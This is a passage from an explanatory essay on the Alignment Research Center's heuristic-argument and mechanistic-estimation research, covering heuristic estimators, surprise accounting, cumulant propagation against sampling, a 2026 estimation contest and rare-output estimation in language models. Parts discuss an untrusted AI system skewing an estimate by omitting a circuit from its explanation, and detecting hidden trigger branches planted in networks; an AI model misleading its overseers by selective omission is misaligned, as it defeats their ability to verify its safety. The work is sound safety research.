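The same method can fail completely. For pairs of primes x and x + 1, the first estimate is again about 5,240 up to a million. Since the expected number of pairs keeps growing with N, presuming independence gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probability of 1 accounted only for chance, and left out the possibility that someone would notice a relation between x being prime and x + 1 being prime.

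The twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many twin primes, still appears to be unproved. By 2019, mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246 (Quanta Magazine, *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems*, 2019). Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, reports a newer human record and a controversy involving OpenAI.

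Mathematicians have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. One is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Alpöge also proved a generalised version, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2022, Christiano and colleagues had described a generalised Riemann hypothesis as unproved but supported by heuristic arguments, so in this case a proof has confirmed the heuristic conclusion.

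They also estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the 105 unsolved number theory problems then listed on Wikipedia. The new proofs make it possible to check how often such arguments reach the correct conclusion.

Better provers may not answer ARC's objection. Christiano and colleagues imagine a complicated function that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern and no bias. It is almost certainly true that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the function's first N values are 1s, because only some special structure in the function could make this false. But a proof would also need some structure to work with, and the function may have none.

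### Heuristic estimators

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns true, false or undecided. A heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity X and a set Π of arguments about it. It always returns a number, G(X, Π), which is its best guess given those arguments. If Π is empty, it returns a default. The input is a set because no single argument is conclusive, and the estimator may have to combine reasons to expect a large X with reasons to expect a small one.

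Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to have six properties, the fourth and sixth of which they can state only informally.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | G(c, Π) = c for any constant c |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY, Π) = aG(X, Π) + bG(Y, Π) |
| Respect for proofs | Any proof that X ≥ 0 has a matching argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are in Π |
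| Irrelevant arguments | Adding an argument with no bearing on X does not change G(X, Π) |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If Π gives no reason to think X and Y are related, G(XY, Π) = G(X, Π) × G(Y, Π) |

One simple candidate estimator takes proofs of upper and lower bounds on X and returns the midpoint between the best bounds, but it isn't linear. Suppose that A and B each equal 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, although the four products always add up to 1.

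Another candidate goes through a circuit of logic gates and treats the inputs to each gate as independent. In a small example with three input bits, it estimates that the circuit outputs 1 for 47% of inputs, but the true figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input. The method has no way to take arguments into account, so pointing out the shared input cannot change its estimate.

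Cumulant propagation, the most developed candidate in the 2022 paper, tracks the correlations that its arguments list and treats the rest as zero. It has all the properties except respect for proofs. Take three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the arguments give a correlation of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but say nothing about X and Z. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

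1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2

although a square cannot be negative. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would break linearity and discard the information that went into them. A better default for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could extend this repair to some other cases, but knew of no efficient way to do it in general. They also knew of no estimator with all six properties.

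Their definition also allows random sampling, which they want to exclude. Suppose a function has 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs and returns 7 on each of 1,000 random ones. Sampling suggests that nearly all the other values are 7 too. The estimator they want, which they call deductive, would correct its estimate for only those 1,000 inputs. It would need an argument from how the function is defined to conclude anything about the rest. This makes it slower to reach the obvious conclusion, but the conclusion is then backed by a reason and does not depend on the tested inputs being typical.

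### Errors that nobody should be able to predict

Even an estimator that is linear and respects proofs can give unreasonable answers. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) therefore explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without calculating any of them, the natural guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The next one is 4, which brings it back to 90. After the first calculation, the estimator should have no reason to expect the second to move its estimate up rather than down. In symbols, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

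G(G(Y, Π), Π′) = G(Y, Π′)

so today's estimate of a later estimate should equal today's estimate of Y. The law of iterated expectations says the same about ordinary averages in probability theory.

This equation gives little help in finding an estimator. A program could satisfy it by recognising questions about its own output and treating them as a special case. The equation also concerns expressions that contain the estimator's own code, so it is of little use for estimating anything else.

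The paper then tries a version called accuracy, which replaces the outer G with a real average over a distribution D of problems:

E[(Y − G(Y, Π)) × Z] = 0

Here Z is any clue that the estimator should have taken into account, such as a simpler estimate of Y. If the errors tended to go up or down with Z, adding a multiple of Z would improve the estimate. Linear regression avoids such a trend by finding the best weighted sum of several clues, but calculating the weights exactly is NP-hard even for some simple problems.

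Accuracy can also favour the wrong estimate. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. For a grid with rows (6, 2) and (3, 1), it is 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12. The permanent is very hard to calculate for large grids, but there are easy estimates:

- The row averages are 4 and 2, so a typical product is 8, and the two products should add up to 16.
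- The column averages are 4.5 and 1.5, which gives 13.5.
- The average of the whole grid is 3, which gives 2 × 3² = 18.

The presumption of independence suggests combining these as 16 × 13.5 / 18, which equals 12 and is exactly right here. But this formula does not satisfy accuracy over any natural distribution of grids. For two-by-two grids with independent standard Gaussian entries, linear regression on the three estimates gives

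0.8 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.4 × (whole-grid estimate)

which is 16.4 for this grid. For a grid with one 1 and three 0s, it gives −0.05, although a grid without negative numbers cannot have a negative permanent. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* rejects accuracy for these reasons and leaves open how to formalise unpredictable errors.

### Surprise accounting

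ARC measures how good an explanation is by how much surprise it leaves, counted in bits. An event with probability q has a surprise of log₂(1/q), so a correct guess about a coin flip counts as 1 bit. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the facts that the explanation includes without explaining. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still looks given those facts.

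ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates along the connections. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation notes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total in bits |
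|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs counts as a coin flip that landed on TRUE. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so specifying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise per output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

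The third explanation compares the 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. The corresponding values therefore start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves with each layer and is −0.125 at the final gate. The two halves are then both FALSE with probability (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 21.9%, and the circuit outputs TRUE with probability 78.1%. Noting the pattern takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that, so someone looking only for large improvements would have stopped here.

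The last explanation adds that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits to state. It follows that the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate is too, and no surprise remains.

To judge when to stop looking for a better explanation, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR gate. That fixed 23 two-way choices, the same number as the total surprise, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

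Christiano and colleagues had suggested a cruder score that treats an argument's length as its surprise. By either measure, checking every input explains nothing, because each check is one more thing that happened to work out. But if a network has memorised unrelated facts, ARC accepts even a long table of those facts as an explanation, unless another explanation has lower total surprise.

The best explanation of the circuit is also a proof, but the best explanation is not always a proof. SHA-256 is a hash function with 256-bit outputs. If we treat its outputs as random, each 256-bit input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ such inputs, so the chance that at least one does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This estimate is not a proof, but no one expects to find a better explanation of the outputs than treating them as random.

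### The largest-of-four network

ARC has also produced a heuristic explanation of the network that outputs the largest of four numbers, in a draft by Gabriel Wu. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of using worst-case bounds. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are. The cubic proof guaranteed 95.3% accuracy on average, and the true average was 99.92%.

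This supports the view that much of the gap came from worst-case assumptions, since a similar analysis did better without them. The test is limited, however, because the network is tiny and running it on every input already gives the answer. Unlike a proved lower bound, a heuristic estimate can also be too high as well as too low.

### When something has been overlooked

Most corrections to a good heuristic estimate are small. The equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers, but Christiano and colleagues estimate the chance that it has one by treating fourth powers as if they were scattered at random. Their first answer is 2.8%. Checking one small case lowers it to 2.3%, and accounting for multiples of a solution also being solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 1.7% and 2.2%.

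For a³ + b³ = c³, the same method gives a probability of 1 that solutions exist. The expected number of solutions grows without limit as the range of numbers grows, but so slowly that it is only about three for numbers below a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. An algebraic formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution must arise from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

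Christiano and colleagues consider such reversals unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive integers, while the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, so the heuristic argument was right that solutions exist. The smallest has d = 422,481.

Estimates of rare events are more fragile than estimates of averages. For example, suppose 15 balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, all moving at one metre per second in random directions. Treating the balls as independent gives an almost exactly 50% chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds, and implies that the small remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. But if all the balls happen to start far enough apart and moving almost parallel to the dividing line, they don't collide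 and are still on the left at time t. The chance of this falls only as 1/t¹⁵, so for large t it accounts for most of the bias. The independence assumption therefore badly underestimates the bias at long times, even though its 50% estimate is accurate. A developer who needs a failure rate below one in a billion has to estimate rare events like this one accurately.

Where sampling is possible, it can show that an argument is missing something. Christiano and colleagues estimated the total weight of all round trips through a network of points that visit each point exactly once. They picked connections at random and treated the condition that one connection leaves each point as independent of the condition that one arrives at each point. This worked well on many networks, but did worse than a naive estimate when a few connections had very large weights, because picking the same connection twice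 breaks both conditions at once. A correction for repeated picks improved the estimates. If a failure is too rare to sample, no such mismatch would appear to prompt a search for what the argument is missing.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

Someone may overlook a relation by accident, or withhold arguments on purpose. Suppose that X is the sum of 10,000 numbers, each of which is 1 or −1 with no visible pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true sum is probably within 200 of it. Each argument is a calculation of one of the numbers. A person who wants a high estimate can present only the 5,000 or so numbers that equal 1. The estimator then returns about 5,000, which is far less accurate than the default estimate even though every argument is correct.

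Letting an opponent reply does not always make the estimate accurate. Suppose 3,000 numbers equal 2 and 6,000 equal −1, so that their sum is 0. One debater reveals a 2 on each turn and the other reveals a −1. After 3,000 turns each, the estimate is 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000, because each argument for a high value moves the estimate further than each argument for a low one. Christiano and colleagues analyse an infinite sum with the same imbalance, in which the debate drives the estimate to infinity although the true sum is finite.

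A person who knew how the debaters had selected their arguments could correct for the selection, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments. An untrusted AI system that supplied a heuristic explanation of a network could therefore change the estimate by leaving out one circuit. Compact proofs don't have this weakness, because if a proof is valid, its theorem is true whatever the system left out.

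Christiano and colleagues think the problem may affect only badly behaved quantities. For many other quantities, they hope to find an estimator G such that some argument a makes G(X, Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains a. For twin primes, a would be a formal version of the correction for small primes, and μ would be the corrected count. Once Π contains a, no further argument, however misleading, should move the estimate far from μ. They knew of no fully precise estimator that achieves this for a wide range of problems without also accepting bad arguments.

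### What a thorough search would be

ARC hopes to make a revisable conclusion robust by searching thoroughly enough for structure, without assuming the worst about whatever the search has not found. Cryptographers come to trust hash functions in this way. They have no proof that SHA-256 lacks exploitable patterns, but many people have looked for them. Arguments that change an estimate about SHA-256 by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but Christiano and colleagues say that an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development.

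The time people have spent looking for an explanation is a poor measure of how thoroughly they have looked, since thoroughness also depends on who was looking. In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave 1. The explanation, which follows from a generalised Riemann hypothesis, took decades to find. Christiano and colleagues expect that people working seriously on such a pattern today would explain it within months or years. They base this on the history of mathematics and on a conjecture, later called the no-coincidence principle, that such patterns always have an explanation.

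Surprise accounting offers a more objective test. A search is thorough when the total surprise has fallen to the amount of optimisation behind the behaviour. For the circuit, both numbers were 23. For a trained network, ARC suggests starting with a general-purpose explanation that has many adjustable numbers and using gradient descent to minimise its total surprise. This would probably have to happen alongside the network's training, to account for how training shaped the weights, including any hidden trigger planted by someone.

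It is unclear whether the test would be sensitive enough to detect a hidden branch. If the full explanation of a large network took a billion bits and the branch took 300, both totals would have to be accurate to about one part in three million to reveal that the branch was missing. It also matters which behaviour is being explained. Hilton's imagined model with the 2032 branch performs well on today's documents without using the branch, so an explanation of that performance could be complete without mentioning it.

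Whether a heuristic argument can give a guarantee depends on what the guarantee has to rule out. A proof can put an upper limit on a network's failure rate, and tests that find no failures can do so with a stated confidence for inputs like those tested. A heuristic argument gives an estimate of the failure rate, but no probability that the estimate will still hold after the next discovery. It lists the structure it relies on, much as a proof lists its assumptions, but its conclusion also assumes that nothing important is missing from the list. Until someone can measure how thorough a search has been, that assumption rests on the judgement of the people who searched.

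## Estimating a network's average and rare outputs from its weights

In 2025, ARC adopted random sampling as a benchmark, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC wants an analysis of the weights to give a more accurate estimate than sampling does for the same amount of computation. This comparison does not depend on anyone's judgement of how thorough a search has been.

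ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which analyzing a network greatly reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a rare probability. Suppose a catastrophe detector, a program that inspects a model's outputs, flags an output only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. The probability of a flagged output is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one such output, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or 3 million in total. These estimates would be rough, because a one-in-a-million event occurs only about once in a million runs. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 300 million runs in total, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

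The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. Suppose some part of the network makes all three hold at once for one input in a billion. Each condition still holds for about one input in a million, so the separate samples look the same as before, but a flagged output is a billion times more likely than estimated. Only an analysis of how the network works could reveal the connection.

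According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC hopes this work will let it estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without having seen an example, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

### The matching sampling principle

The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output over random inputs. Write ε² for 1/N, so that a smaller ε means more runs and a more accurate estimate. For networks with random weights θ, the matching sampling principle is the conjecture that there is an estimator G with three properties:

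1. It takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error is at most that of sampling, on average over the random weights: E_θ[(G(θ, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_θ[Var_x(M_θ(x))].
3. It is mechanistic.

A more general version covers trained weights, and there the estimator also receives advice, a formal description of the network's structure.

G estimates a particular network's average output from its weights. But the bound only limits G's error averaged over networks, so its error on some networks may be much larger. At most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times the average.

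ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, it means what Christiano and colleagues called deductive: a mechanistic estimator may run the network, but it does not rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument gives 50%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates share an input, the estimator can use an explanation that identifies the shared input to correct its answer without running the circuit. Alternatively, the output may depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible settings. The estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 settings, which counts as mechanistic because every case that matters has been checked.

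This is also the main reason to believe the principle. A deviation of one percentage point from 50% heads is ordinary in 2,500 coin flips but practically impossible in 2¹⁰⁰. So either the deviation has a cause that someone can point out, or it comes from so few effectively random cases that the estimator could check them in the time it would take to detect the deviation by sampling.

The same example shows why ARC does not aim to beat sampling in every case. If time allows only 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the 1,024 cases and count the rest as 50/50. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. When the remaining uncertainty is random, understanding the circuit helps little. ARC expects much larger gains in trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

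ARC first met the standard on simpler problems. One is to estimate the share of all directions in space that lie within 90 degrees of every one of k randomly chosen vectors. This share is also the chance that a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros. The algorithm adds the vectors one at a time, and after each one it replaces its description of the remaining directions with the best-fitting polynomial of limited degree. ARC has adapted the method to permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s, and to estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

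### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

ARC's method for neural networks is a developed form of cumulant propagation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Each of the network's L hidden layers has n neurons, which apply ReLU to weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

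Sampling sends one input after another through the network. Cumulant propagation instead sends through a summary of the whole distribution of inputs. The simplest useful summary consists of a mean for every neuron and a covariance for every pair, and the method updates it as follows:

1. At the input, all means are 0, all variances are 1 and all covariances between different inputs are 0.
2. At a weighted sum with weight matrix W, the list of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. This step is exact for any distribution.
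3. At a ReLU, the method treats each neuron's weighted sum as a Gaussian with the current mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its mean after ReLU is then μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ(t) is the probability that it is below t. A similar formula gives the variance.
4. The covariance between two different neurons is multiplied by the probability that the one is positive and by the probability that the other is. This is because a neuron with a negative sum outputs 0 and passes on no variation.
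5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for each hidden layer. After the final weighted sum, the means are the estimate.

The Gaussian assumption in step 3 is the main source of error. It is reasonable in a wide network because each weighted sum has many small, nearly unrelated terms, and such sums are close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

### A case small enough to do by hand

The assumption can fail badly in a narrow network, such as one that applies ReLU to each of two independent standard Gaussian inputs, adds the results and applies ReLU again.

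After the first ReLU, each value has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π) = 0.341. Their sum has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826, and all these figures are exact up to rounding.

At the second ReLU, the method treats the sum as a Gaussian. The ratio μ/σ is 0.966, for which Φ is 0.833 and φ is 0.250, so the estimated mean is

0.798 × 0.833 + 0.826 × 0.250 = 0.871

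But the sum of two non-negative numbers is non-negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing and the true mean is still 0.798. The estimate is too high because a Gaussian with this mean and variance is negative 17% of the time. ReLU would raise those negative values to 0, but the actual sum has none.

Higher cumulants describe how a distribution differs from a Gaussian, for which all of them beyond the second are 0. The third cumulant of a quantity X with mean μ is the average of (X − μ)³, and it is positive when large values spread out further than small ones do. For each of the two values after the first ReLU it is 0.326. Cumulants of independent quantities add up, so for the sum it is 0.653. The resulting correction to the mean after a ReLU is

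−(third cumulant)/6 × (μ/σ) × φ(μ/σ)/σ² = −0.039

This lowers the estimate from 0.871 to 0.833 and removes about half the error. Adding a correction for the fourth cumulant lowers it only to 0.832, because a few cumulants poorly describe a distribution with a sharp edge at 0, and a sum of two terms still has that edge.

The sum is smoother with n terms than with two. In the networks that Wu and colleagues study, the weights also have random signs, so the third cumulants of the terms partly cancel, and the third cumulant of a weighted sum shrinks roughly as 1/n.

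### Higher orders

Cumulant propagation can track cumulants up to any order K. Each triple of neurons has a third-order cumulant, which is the average product of the three neurons' deviations from their means. At a weighted sum, these cumulants combine linearly, as covariances do. The method replaces each ReLU with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials fitted to the range where a Gaussian with that neuron's mean and variance usually falls. A formula then gives the cumulants of these polynomials from the cumulants of their inputs, and the method keeps only the formula's largest terms.

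Cutting the formula off works well for pairs of different neurons but badly for a neuron paired with itself. If two standard Gaussian sums have a correlation of 0.1, step 4 gives a covariance of 0.0250 after ReLU, and the next term in the formula adds only 0.0008. In wider networks the correlations are weaker, so the omitted terms shrink. But a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so the same cutoff gives a variance of 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341, and widening the network does not reduce this error.

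Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated neurons separately, as step 3 does by calculating variances directly. For odd K, they also track one extra number that summarizes the most important cumulants of the next order. When they removed both refinements, the squared error no longer fell as the networks became wider, and the method performed worse than sampling.

### What the theorems guarantee

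With cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. The table shows how the computing time grows with n, leaving out constant factors and depth. The factorised version stores cumulants of order 3 and above in compressed form, which saves a factor of n without changing the estimate.

| Highest order K | Squared error | Basic version | Factorised version | Sampling with the same error |
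|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

K must be a whole number, so for an error target between two rows, the method must use the row with the longer running time. For example, a squared error just below 1/n requires K = 2 and time n³, which is no better than sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version takes time of order n²/ε² for a squared error of order ε², the same as sampling. The factorised version takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less, if ε² is at most of order 1/n².

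The proofs assume random Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of layers. They also require a polynomial activation function, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to other functions. The target error may shrink as the width grows, but no faster than some fixed inverse power of the width. Like the principle itself, the error bound is an average over random weights. The theorems describe what happens as the width grows without limit, so they give no guarantee at a width of 256 or any other particular width.

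### What happened at real widths

Wu and colleagues therefore tested the method on ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer. They treated the average of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random runs as the true answer, and compared methods by their squared error for a given number of arithmetic operations.

| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
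| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. The activation functions GELU and tanh gave results similar to those for ReLU.

These comparisons count operations, not elapsed time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware. The counts also leave out operations that the current code performs but a better implementation could skip. With today's code, sampling is still the better choice for a network with many layers.

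Depth is the more fundamental problem. Each layer's approximation errors carry into the next layer's input, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ. If it grows at that rate, doubling the number of layers multiplies the squared error by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4. It also roughly quadruples the factorised version's computing time, while sampling's time only doubles and its error stays the same. The advantage over sampling would then fall by a factor of about 16 for K = 3 and 32 for K = 4, which is roughly what the table shows. Wu and colleagues believe a better mechanistic method could avoid this growth in error, but they have not found one.

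### The 2026 estimation challenge

To find better methods, ARC launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron. The score depends mainly on the squared error in the last layer, and the contest limits arithmetic operations instead of running time. Programs may use any method, including sampling. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says its organisers strongly expect the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

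In a warm-up round on networks with 8 layers, the best entries appeared to combine third-order cumulant propagation with small learned networks that corrected its estimates. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and kept the width at 256 neurons, with a budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling.

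One contestant collected the published entries in *A technique census of Phase 1*. Methods that tracked only the first two cumulants stopped improving at a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. Most of this error was in the estimated means. Each layer passed on the error from earlier layers almost unchanged and added some of its own, so the error built up over all 32 layers. The gain from tracking third cumulants fell from 46-fold at a depth of 4 to 1.3-fold at 32, and a program that tracked fourth cumulants ran out of memory. Multiplying the second-order estimate by 0.992, a number nobody had derived from theory, did about as well as the full third-order method with 1/500 of the computation.

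One of the stronger published entries, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), ran the network on fixed inputs instead of random ones. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so only the input's direction needs testing. The entry used 66,048 directions, spaced so evenly that averaging any polynomial of degree up to 5 over them gives its exact average over all directions. It scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. The method still treats the tested inputs as representative of the rest, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense.

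The published entries may not be typical. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the leaders had published nothing, and that their squared errors were about a hundred times lower than those of the best published entries. Errors that small are close to the noise in the contest's reference answers, so the census does not settle whether the leaders used a better technique or partly fitted that noise.

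For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, matching the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. On 10 September 2026, an entry based on third cumulants and a simplified version of the fourth ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard. Submissions closed on 17 October.

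The contest shows that known mechanistic methods can do worse than sampling even on random networks, if the networks are deep and narrow enough. This does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is only the claim that a good estimator exists.

### Rare outputs of random networks

For safety, a network's average output matters less than the probability of a rare one, which sampling estimates poorly. Suppose the true probability is one in a million and there is time for 5,695 runs. More than 99% of the time, no run produces the rare output and the estimate is 0. Otherwise, one run does and the estimate is 1/5,695, which is 176 times too high. The square root of the average squared error is about 13 times the true probability. Always answering 0 is more accurate by this measure, because its error equals the true probability.

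Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on this task. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Across 205 random networks, they compared third-order propagation with sampling methods that used about as much computation, equivalent to 5,695 network runs.

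For probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times smaller than 1/5,695, propagation had a relative error below 30%. It remained the most accurate method down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. Below that, no method was much better than answering 0.

The third cumulant matters more for rare events than for common ones. Suppose a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and is Gaussian apart from a third cumulant of 0.02. The third cumulant raises the probability of being more than two standard deviations above the mean by about 2%. For a true Gaussian, the probability of being more than five above is about one in 3.5 million, and the third cumulant raises it by about 41%.

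The experiment confirmed this. One alternative estimated the mean and variance of each final sum by sampling and then assumed a Gaussian. It did worse than propagation, mostly because it ignored the higher cumulants. Another also estimated the third cumulant by sampling. It did better than the first but still worse than propagation, so calculating the third cumulant from the weights was more accurate than estimating it from samples.

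### Training on the estimate

An estimate calculated from the weights can also be differentiated with respect to them, so gradient descent can use it in place of a loss measured on examples. Ordinary training may never draw an example of a rare, very harmful event, and so may never teach the network to avoid it, but gradient descent could still reduce an estimate of the event's probability.

Wu and colleagues tested this on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Both networks had four hidden layers, with 16 neurons per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student, and the teacher's weights were random. Over 256 training steps, the student learned from estimates based on means and covariances, without running on any inputs. It did slightly worse than a student trained on 36 random inputs per step, which took about as much computation.

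Training makes the student's weights less random, and the method's guarantees cover only random ones. Wu and colleagues also suggest that sampling errors partly cancel from one step to the next because they are random, whereas a calculated estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step. The task contained no rare dangerous event, so the experiment did not test the benefit ARC hopes for.

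### Rare outputs of language models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton had already studied rare outputs in trained networks, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. For each problem, they chose a distribution of inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and tried to estimate how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs of the model, but allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs.

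Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely than under the real distribution, that input is given a weight of 1/1,000. The first method used gradients to find which tokens at each position made the target output more likely, and shifted the distribution towards them. The second took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and favoured inputs closer to producing the target.

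Their other two methods used ordinary inputs and extrapolated from the model's internal activations. The simpler one fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and calculated how often the gap would close. Quadratic logit decomposition, the method closest to ARC's ideas, split the model's final activations into a component in a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then presumed that the two were independent and combined the component from each run with the remainder from every run. With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4 billion combinations, enough to include some very rare outcomes.

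Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the measure penalises underestimating a danger more than overestimating it. By this measure, both forms of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the fitted Gaussian, and all four methods did better than naive sampling. The gradient-based search did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones.

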